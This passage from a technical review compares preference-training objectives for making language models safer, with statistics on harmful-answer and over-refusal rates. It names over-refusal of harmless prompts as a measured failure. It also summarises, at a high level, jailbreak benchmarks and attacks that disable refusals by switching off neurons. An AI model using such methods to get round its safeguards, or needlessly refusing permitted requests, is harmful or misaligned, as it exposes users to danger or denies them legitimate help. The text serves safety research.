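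Test prompts can also leak into the training data. HarmBench and XSTest are public, and a model trained to refuse those exact requests may do well on them and badly on new ones. Researchers can search the training set for copies with the method Larsen used to remove duplicates when merging two prompt sets. Larsen ignored capital letters and extra spaces, then discarded any prompt that was at least 90% similar to an earlier one. This search would probably miss a paraphrase, such as a request to read a husband's messages when the test asks about a partner's phone.

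Rewriting the test prompts is another way to check whether they leaked into training, because a model that has memorised them should do worse on new wording. But models can also do worse for other reasons. Islam and colleagues put the same requests in different styles of Bengali and got harmful or partly harmful answers 63.3% of the time with formal newspaper prose and 45.8% of the time with casual messages. A rise in harmful answers after rewriting is therefore evidence of a leak only if it is larger than the rise for a similar model that never saw the prompts.

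### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some tests that developers present as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety score, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer:

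| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as scored by a language model | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with token-string attacks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| HarmBench with human-written attacks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
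| HarmBench with attacks by a language model | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score, for example, just by training a larger model. On jailbreak tests, however, the more capable models in the study resisted attacks slightly less well. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a test good. A test that gave random scores would have a low correlation too.

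Comparing objectives on one base model removes most of this problem, but training can still change the model's abilities. If one objective leaves the model unable to write working code, the model's harmful rate for cybercrime will fall. A capability test before and after training would reveal this.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 3% of 400 prompts and model B to 5%. The difference is only eight answers. If each model faced its own random sample of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would be

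$$(0.05-0.03) \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.97}{400}+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{400}} \;=\; 0.02 \pm 0.027$$

The interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so Model A could be nearly five points safer than Model B or slightly less safe. If the true rates were 3% and 5%, a researcher would need about 1,500 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In most comparisons, though, both models answer the same prompts. A paired test makes use of this by ignoring the prompts on which the models did equally well. Let b be the number of prompts on which only A gave a harmful answer, and c the number on which only B did. If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is as likely to count against A as against B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the data. With n prompts, the approximate 95% interval for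 the difference is

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}\,}$$

Both rows below have 12 harmful answers from A and 20 from B:

| Harmful from A only | Harmful from B only | Harmful from both | 95% interval, in points | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 2 ± 1.5 | 2% |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 ± 2.4 | 15% |

In the first row, B fails on nearly everything that A fails on and on nine other prompts, which is fairly strong evidence that A is safer. In the second row, the models mostly fail on different prompts, so the same two-point difference could easily be chance. A reader who sees only the harmful rates cannot tell which case applies, so researchers should publish the result for every prompt.

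Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If 400 prompts consist of 80 requests, each worded five ways, a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the 400 prompts provide only as much information as 133 independent ones, and an interval of ±2.7 points widens to ±4.7. Islam and colleagues, who wrote each request in five forms, grouped related prompts in their paired tests. They also used bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating a result on thousands of random resamples of the data.

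A score of zero also needs an uncertainty interval. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, but a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1.5% would get the same result about one time in twenty. The difference in needless refusals is clearer, with SafeDPO's rate 9.2 percentage points above Safe RLHF's, give or take 4.6.

A large table will also contain some differences that look significant by luck. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally safe, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would find between one and two "significant" differences on average. Naming the main comparison in advance or using a stricter threshold reduces this problem.

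### A protocol for comparing objectives

1. Choose at least two base models, ideally from different developers, since an objective that helps one may not help another.
2. Run SFT once on each base model. Start every method from that checkpoint and test the checkpoint itself as a baseline.
3. Give every method the same prompts, answers and labels. If one objective uses safety labels that another ignores, add a simple control that uses them too. Search the training data for copies and close paraphrases of the test prompts.
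4. Fix the tuning budget before starting, in both runs and computing time. Choose settings on separate validation prompts and keep the results of every trial.
5. Train each method with at least three seeds at its chosen settings, and more if the results vary as much as Safe RLHF's did.
6. Test with plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look dangerous and ordinary questions. Include some new prompts that nobody has published.
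7. Use the same system prompt, length limit and temperatures for every model. One answer per prompt is usually enough at temperature 0, but take at least five at temperature 1.0.
8. Pick a judge that had no part in making the training data, and publish its full instructions. Repeat the judging with several wordings. Have people label a random sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.
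9. Compare the methods with paired tests that keep related prompts together. Show the result for each training seed as well as the average.
10. Report the harmful rate and the over-refusal rate side by side for every run, each with its interval and broken down by category. Put helpfulness on harmless requests and general ability in the same table, so that a model can't appear safe merely because it refuses too much or has lost the ability to answer.

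## Why a lower training loss can leave a model unsafe

The DPO loss depends only on how far a policy has moved towards the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones in the training pairs. Safety depends on the answers the policy writes to new prompts, so the loss can fall while the model stays as dangerous as before. This is the main argument for focusing less on the choice of loss and more on which pairs to train on and what happens during training. The protocol above keeps the data fixed to compare losses, while most of the experiments in this section keep DPO and change something else.

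### Likelihood displacement

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so that the loss on every pair is 0.69. Training could then end in any of these three ways:

| Outcome | Chosen answer's log-probability | Rejected answer's log-probability | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer rises | −40 to −27 | −42, unchanged | 0.24 |
| Both answers fall | −40 to −45 | −42 to −60 | 0.24 |
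| The order stays wrong | −60 to −55 | −40 to −48 | 0.24 |

In each row, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 13 relative to the rejected answer's. Multiplying by β gives 1.3, so the loss, −log σ(1.3), is 0.24 in both rows. The first row shows what most people would expect preference training to do. The second row shows likelihood displacement, which leaves the chosen answer about 150 times less likely than it was.

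That fall isn't alarming by itself. Any particular 50-token answer is very improbable, and a drop in log-probability from −40 to −45 lowers the typical probability of each token only from 45% to 41%. Users won't notice if the policy now gives the same advice in slightly different words. Safety depends on which other answers gain the probability that these two lost, and the training loss has no term for those answers.

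Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall, the policy must be moving probability to answers outside the training data, and those answers may be undesirable.

A tiny invented model shows how a harmful answer can benefit. Suppose there are only three possible answers to the spyware request, and one number, θ, sets how strongly the model favours the wording of a refusal. The spyware answer has none of that wording and scores 0, the warning has some and scores θ, and the one-line refusal has the most and scores 2θ. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. A labeller prefers the warning to the one-line refusal, and the only way for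 training to fit that preference is to lower θ:

| Answer | Probability at θ = 0.5 | Probability at θ = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware instructions (not in the pair) | 18.6% | 78.6% |
| Warning (chosen) | 30.7% | 17.5% |
| One-line refusal (rejected) | 50.6% | 3.9% |

With β = 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13, and the model now gives the spyware answer most of the time. A real model has billions of parameters and can often learn to be less curt without becoming less cautious. The risk arises when both answers in a pair share the quality that was keeping the harmful answer unlikely, and the rejected answer has more of it. Pairs of two acceptable answers, which are common in HH-RLHF, could have this structure, but training on pairs where the spyware answer is the rejected one would make that answer less likely.

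Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, observed displacement harming a model's general ability rather than its safety. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, and the model scored worse on general benchmarks than before. The researchers suspect that both answers were much better than the model's own, and that training therefore made good answers less likely.

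### Ranking accuracy

The last row of the first table shows a different failure. The reference model gave the rejected answer a far higher probability than the chosen one. Training narrowed the gap, but the rejected answer is still about 1,100 times more likely.

To find out how common this is, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested open models that developers had trained with RLHF or DPO, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Most scored below 60%. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four of the models scored between 40% and 42%. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised those scores to between 53% and 54%.

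Perfect training would have done much better. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, enough to overturn all but the largest errors in the reference model. By this formula, ideal versions of the four models would rank between 93% and 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly. These percentages are medians over a range of β values and are not adjusted for length.

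Those four models may never have trained on pairs like these, so the researchers also ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF. When the validation loss of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Let c be the reference model's error on a pair, meaning the rejected answer's log-probability minus the chosen one's. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss can be at most 0.47 for an error of 5, 0.13 for an error of 20, and 0.007 for an error of 50. In the last row of the table the error is 20, so a loss of 0.24 is too high. Training usually stops long before the loss on such pairs gets low enough,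 because by then the policy is overfitting the rest of the data.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still be safe. Long answers have lower total probabilities than short ones, so a policy can give a curt reply a higher probability than a careful one and still write careful replies. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their comparison with win rates is more worrying. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Later, the win rate dropped even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. A developer who watched only the loss, even on a separate test set, would have trained for too long. The win rate measured general quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmful answers became more common.

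The researchers suggest starting from a better reference model or collecting preferences on the policy's own recent answers. The policy already assigns fairly high probability to those answers, so training should have fewer large errors to overcome.

### Seven sources of answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, directly tested whether a model learns safety better from its own answers. They ran the same SFT on six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using half general and half safety data. They then built preference pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained each model on each set with DPO.

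GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Chosen over rejected | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer people preferred, over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
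| Larger model's answer, over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best over worst from the six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best over worst from eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

The pool of eleven consisted of the six models, four larger models, and GPT-4o. A reward model chose the answers in the three "best over worst" rows.

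Using GPT-4o as a teacher was among the worst options for making a small model safer, though it seems an obvious choice. The choice of source made almost no difference to general ability. When the team built pairs in the same ways for 10,000 general prompts, each model's average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by at most two percentage points between sources. Those scores come from separate training runs, not from the models in the table.

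Besides using a different source, the last row had no reward model to check that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the model's own, and some pairs may have had little to do with safety. The first three rows all used a reward model, so comparing them is fairer. Among these, the advantage of a model's own answers is smaller, with an average attack success rate of 14%, compared with 22% for the pool of eleven and 28% for the pool of six.

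With 100 prompts, that advantage is uncertain for any single model. For Qwen 2.5, the gap between 29% and 39% is 10 points, plus or minus about 13. A model's own answers gave the lowest rate in all six columns, which is harder to explain by chance, although all the models were tested on the same 100 prompts. The team reports the same advantage after repeating the training with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

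The result also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues also use a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer lacks the stock phrases of a refusal. On that measure, the pool of eleven did best or tied for best on every model, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for a model's own answers. But the phrase search is crude. After training on the human-labelled pairs, Mistral 0.1 had an attack success rate of 90% on this measure, compared with 4% when GPT-4o was the judge.

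But GPT-4o's scores have a problem too. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Three of the trained models describe in general terms what such a script would do but provide no code, and GPT-4o gives each reply the maximum harm score. HarmBench's rules would probably count none of these replies as harmful. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore reflect how willing the models sound.

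All 100 test prompts came from the start of one benchmark, AdvBench, and asked for something harmful, so the test could not show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. The experiment is good evidence against simply pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, but less convincing evidence that a model should learn only from its own answers.

### Learning the style instead of the rule

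When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the resulting model was less safe than when the model wrote both answers itself. In that case, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues think that when the two answers in a pair come from different models, the model being trained can learn to tell who wrote an answer instead of what makes it safe.

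The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from a model's own almost perfectly, but its scores overlapped when both answers came from the same model.

An easy distinction could be harmful because of how the DPO gradient weights each pair. The weight is σ(−m), where m is β times the chosen answer's lead. It is 0.5 at the start and only 0.007 when m reaches 5. Suppose a base model often continues past its answer and invents the user's next message, as the models in this study sometimes did, while GPT-4o always stops cleanly. The policy can widen its lead on every pair at once by making invented messages less likely. The pairs then have almost no further effect on training, even though the policy has learned nothing about whether to supply spyware.

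This explanation is plausible, but the team's tests did not confirm it. They took the pairs that contained a human-preferred answer and one from Llama 2, and removed three possible cues in turn. Matching the average lengths changed the attack success rate from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. If the policy relied on a shortcut, it used some other cue or several at once.

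Making the answers harder to tell apart didn't always help either. Across all models and sources, attack success was lowest when the classifier's task was moderately difficult. If two answers are nearly indistinguishable, there may be no consistent difference in safety to learn. The human-labelled pairs fit this account fairly well. Versions of Alpaca wrote both answers, so they are hard to tell apart by writer. Training on these pairs worked about as well as training on the pools, even though the answers came from a model other than the one being trained.

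### Do weak answers contradict this?

Geng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about other models' answers. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference training can teach a model to write better answers than either one in a pair, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. The size of the difference, or delta, matters more than the quality of either answer.

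The simplest test measured the number of bold section headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on replies with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the preference was reversed and 6.1 when both replies in each pair had the same number of headings.

The team then tried the idea on general ability. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on about 265,000 pairs in which a small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer. For comparison, they tested the version that Tülu's developers had trained on answers from much stronger models, with GPT-4o as the ranker. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last two columns each average three safety tests:

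| Preference data | Eleven general tests | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu's original preference data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The general results agree with *More is Less*, where the source of the answers hardly affected general scores, and the safety results don't contradict it. All four datasets improved general ability but made the model easier to jailbreak, by 15 points for the model with the best general ability. Refusals of plain harmful requests barely changed, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed the drop in safety.

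Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets shared, contained few useful lessons about safety. They also note that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training a model to prefer its answers may have taught unsafe behavior. This second explanation doesn't fit the Llama pairs. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 versus 74.4), yet training Tülu to prefer its answers still lowered Tülu's score by 8 points.

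The researchers also proved a version of their hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. They describe each model by the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Let a₀ be the value for the student, and a_c and a_r the values for the better and worse teachers. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves if

$$(a_c - a_r)(1-a_0^2) > a_0\,\varepsilon$$

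where ε measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's own errors. If the student is at 0.8 and the teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.072, so the student can learn from two worse teachers provided that ε is below 0.09. Unrelated errors hardly overlap when there are many dimensions. Safety errors may be less obliging, because the same disguise, such as a role-playing story, often fools many chat models.

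The delta learning results still disagree with those from the GPT-4o pairs. In both sets of pairs, knowing which model wrote an answer always reveals whether it was chosen, yet training on the delta learning pairs made the model more capable. This clue therefore doesn't stop all useful learning. DPO exaggerates whatever separates the two answers, and the heading experiment suggests this could explain both results. The model improves if the difference is better reasoning, but it doesn't become safer if the difference is GPT-4o's style. A direct test would use pairs of answers to harmful prompts from two small models, with the safer model writing the chosen answers.

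### Repairs that change the pull of each answer

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting to a difference in how well the model "comprehends" the two answers. They estimate comprehension by how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. They call this score mutual information (I).

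To test whether an imbalance does harm, the researchers split 20,000 pairs in half by the size of the gap between the two scores and ran ordinary DPO on each half. Training on the large-gap pairs gave the chosen answers a wider lead but produced a less safe model. The harm was small for Mistral 7B, at 1.28 points on StrongREJECT (about four of its 313 harmful requests) and 4 points on the unsafe half of XSTest (about eight prompts).

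Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by separate weights:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{\,a}}{I_w^{\,a}+I_l^{\,a}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{\,a}}{I_w^{\,a}+I_l^{\,a}}$$

The answer with the higher score gets the smaller weight. With a = 1.5, the recommended setting, and scores of 1 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. A further factor keeps the total pull of the pair the same as in DPO. This is the share of answers judged safe on StrongREJECT:

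| Model | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% |

B-DPO also came first on all three models in the other safety tests, which included two kinds of jailbreak. Some of those leads are tiny, and one attack used only 50 requests. Zhao and colleagues compared values of a on Qwen2 using StrongREJECT itself, which probably inflates the 92.0% result. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so the main results don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

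B-DPO may also make likelihood displacement worse. On unsafe prompts, the models tended to give the safe answer a higher score, as in the example above. B-DPO then pushes the safe answer up about half as hard as DPO does and the unsafe one down about one and a half times as hard, which makes it easier for both probabilities to fall.

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of whole pairs instead. The researchers found that during long DPO runs, a small part of each batch came to supply most of the gradient, while accuracy on validation pairs stalled or fell. After the first 30% of training, their method selects a few pairs on which the policy strongly disagrees with the label and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. It then lowers the highest losses in the batch part of the way towards a threshold.

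Suppose β times the chosen answer's lead is −3, so the policy has moved firmly towards the rejected answer. The ordinary loss is 3.05 and the loss for the reversed pair is 0.05. Averaging the two gives 1.55. If the threshold is 0.9 and the method moves the loss halfway there, the final loss is 1.22.

This makes sense if the label is wrong, but otherwise CompassDPO gives less weight to the pairs from which the policy has most to learn. BSO does nearly the opposite, giving extra weight to pairs in which the safe answer is not far enough ahead. Each method beat its rivals in its developers' tests, and the better choice probably depends on how many labels are wrong.

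The CompassDPO team tested this by reversing some of the training labels for Pythia 2.8B. The table shows the attack success rates according to one of their two judges. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that makes DPO more cautious about unreliable pairs:

| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 66.3% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
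| 30% | 69.1% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO performed best, although Dr.DPO achieved most of the same improvement. The gap between them was even smaller on four outside benchmarks, where the average rates for Llama 3 8B were 1.95% with CompassDPO, 2.09% with Dr.DPO and 22.85% with DPO. All these methods trained on the same pairs, so the results are evidence against the claim that only the data matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CompassDPO does not specifically target over-refusal.

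Their results also seem to show delta learning for safety. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 32% to 71%, while DPO lowered it to 21%. SFT examples in such experiments are usually the chosen answers, and many chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe. If SFT used the chosen answers here too, learning to copy the less harmful answer made the model less safe, while learning to prefer it to a worse one made the model safer than it was before training.

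### Spreading safety through the network

A model can also reach a low loss by concentrating its safe behavior in a small part of the network. Earlier researchers found that switching off a few thousand neurons can remove a chat model's refusals while leaving its other abilities almost intact. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can do this.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, keep the DPO loss but change which neurons the model can use to reduce it. They first compare the model's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and mark the neurons whose activity differs most. They switch off the most important of these before starting DPO, then switch off more as training continues, until the model has to refuse without any of the marked neurons. Switching them all off at once would have damaged the model's general ability,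 and the researchers expected that recovering from this would take much more data. At the end of training, they switch all the marked neurons back on.

Training used 1,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 harmless examples. The researchers then repeated the attack that had identified the neurons, searching the trained model for new ones to remove. For Llama 3 8B, the average harm score over 313 requests fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two attacks that disable refusals in other ways also became much weaker.

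More surprisingly, the models resisted ordinary jailbreak prompts better, although the training data contained none. These are average attack success rates over ten ways of rewording 440 harmful requests:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The "after" figures include the effects of both 1,000 extra safety pairs and switching neurons off. Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence, did slightly better on the reworded requests for Llama 3 8B, with 16.1%. It was also nearly as good against the attack used to identify the neurons, with a harm score of 0.16. But it hardly helped against NeuroStrike, another attack that removes neurons, with a harm score of 0.79 compared with 0.03 for the new method.

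Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% on 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The training data included the benchmark's other 150 harmless prompts, which are very similar, so prompts from another source would be a stricter test.

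## What changes when only the objective changes

The choice of objective affects safety even when the base model and training data stay the same. In the studies that come closest to testing this, models trained on the same examples differ several-fold in how often they give harmful answers. But the safest objective varies from study to study, and none both tunes every method equally and trains each with several seeds.

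### Four objectives from one checkpoint

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on Meta's LLaMA-7B. Every run started from the same SFT checkpoint, trained only on general instructions. The preference data combined about 9,700 general examples with about 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one. The paper also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers to a prompt and PPO's reward model picks one.

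The safety test used 2,465 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two unfamiliar sets, BeaverTails (700 prompts) and DataAdvisor (1,000). Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer against a good reference answer. These are the percentages of prompts that drew a harmful answer at temperature 1.0:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
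| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

On familiar prompts, the four objectives are within seven points of one another, and KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. The differences are much larger on DataAdvisor's unfamiliar prompts, where ORPO and KTO give harmful answers to between a third and a half of the prompts, while PPO and DPO do so about 2% of the time.

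Janiak and colleagues write that DPO was the safest method throughout, but PPO is slightly ahead on DataAdvisor in their own figures. PPO's lead on that dataset is clearer at temperature 0.1, with 0.4% against DPO's 2.6%. DPO leads on BeaverTails by 6.9 points, plus or minus 3.7, but that margin of error covers only the choice of prompts. The team reports one result per method, so nobody knows how much a second training run would change the order.

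The researchers suspect that ORPO did badly because its loss includes an SFT term. The model may have learned to copy particular safe replies without learning when to give them. It probably wasn't imitating unsafe replies, since every safety pair contained a safe one. The researchers did not train a version with a smaller SFT term, which would have tested this.

The reward model improved safety much more when used for PPO than when used to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. The SFT model gave harmful answers to 91.3% of the DataAdvisor prompts. If its 16 attempts at each prompt were independent, at least one would be safe on about 77% of the prompts, but the answer the reward model picked was safe on only 26%. Either the SFT model gave harmful answers to the same prompts every time, or the reward model scored harmful answers above safe ones. PPO used the same reward model and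 produced safe answers 98% of the time.

The judge seems reliable enough for differences of this size. Human annotators checked a sample of 1,920 answers, spread over safety and four other qualities, and agreed with the judge on 98.4% of the safety ratings. That figure doesn't correct for chance agreement, and the paper doesn't break it down by method. The judge model also drafted the reference answers for both unfamiliar sets, although people then corrected them.

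False refusals are harder to assess because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions rather than questions that merely sound dangerous. PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO each refused at most about 5% of these prompts, but that doesn't show whether DPO and PPO became safer by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. DPO's refusals tended to be better than PPO's. On DataAdvisor, 74.7% of DPO's refusals matched the reference answer in explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative, compared with 32.8% of PPO's.

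The team did not tune the methods equally. It adjusted the KL penalty for PPO because false refusals rose steeply when the policy moved too far from the reference model, but it reports no tuning for the other three methods. The base model is also from 2023 and had little safety training, so the gaps in the table are a poor guide to the gaps between the same objectives on a current model.

### How Suan's loss works

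*Suan* presents a new objective and tests it on many more base models. Its designers started from the gradient they wanted and worked back to a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\big(\tfrac{u}{2}\big)$$

As before, u is an answer's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The first term compares the two answers' current probabilities. The second is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and grows as an answer's probability moves away from its starting value in either direction.

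DPO's weight on a pair depends on how far the policy has moved since training began, so at the start every pair counts equally. Suan's weight depends on which answer is more probable now. With τ = 1, the value the team chose, the weights at the start of training are:

| Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Weight in DPO | Weight in Suan's first term |
|---|---|---|---|
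| −40 | −45 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| −40 | −40 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| −45 | −40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Suan therefore spends almost all its effort on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, which are the pairs DPO often fails to correct.

The second term also limits how far training goes. With β = 0.1, its pull on each answer never exceeds 0.05. If a pair starts far in the wrong order, the first term's push falls to 0.05 when the chosen answer becomes about seven times as probable as the rejected one, and the two terms roughly balance at that point. DPO has no such stopping point if a pair always carries the same label. Because the second term applies to each answer separately, it also resists likelihood displacement. In the team's measurements on Gemma 2, the chosen answers became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

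The loss uses total probabilities without adjusting for length, which could matter a great deal for safety data. Suppose a short refusal has a log-probability of −20 and a long spyware guide has −130. The refusal is already far more probable in total, so Suan gives the pair almost no weight, even if the model often writes such guides. This could make Suan refuse less often than DPO and also make it less safe. The team didn't test this explanation, but its results are consistent with it.

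### Suan against DPO, IPO and SafeDPO

*Suan* used pre-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from eight families: Mistral, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen3, Yi 1.5, DeepSeek and OLMo 3. Each model went through SFT on the Alpaca instructions and then preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The dataset's safety labels were used to build ordinary preference pairs, and SafeDPO also received the labels themselves.

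The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's separate results. The harmful rate covers four sets of plain harmful requests: Malicious Instruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. Quality is a judge model's rating from 1 to 5 on three sets of general instructions.

| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Quality |
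|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Suan's clearest advantage is over IPO. It refused about as many harmless prompts as IPO and gave fewer harmful answers in all 32 combinations of model and test. A setting that only made training gentler or stronger would probably change both rates together, so this looks like a real difference between the two methods as the team ran them.

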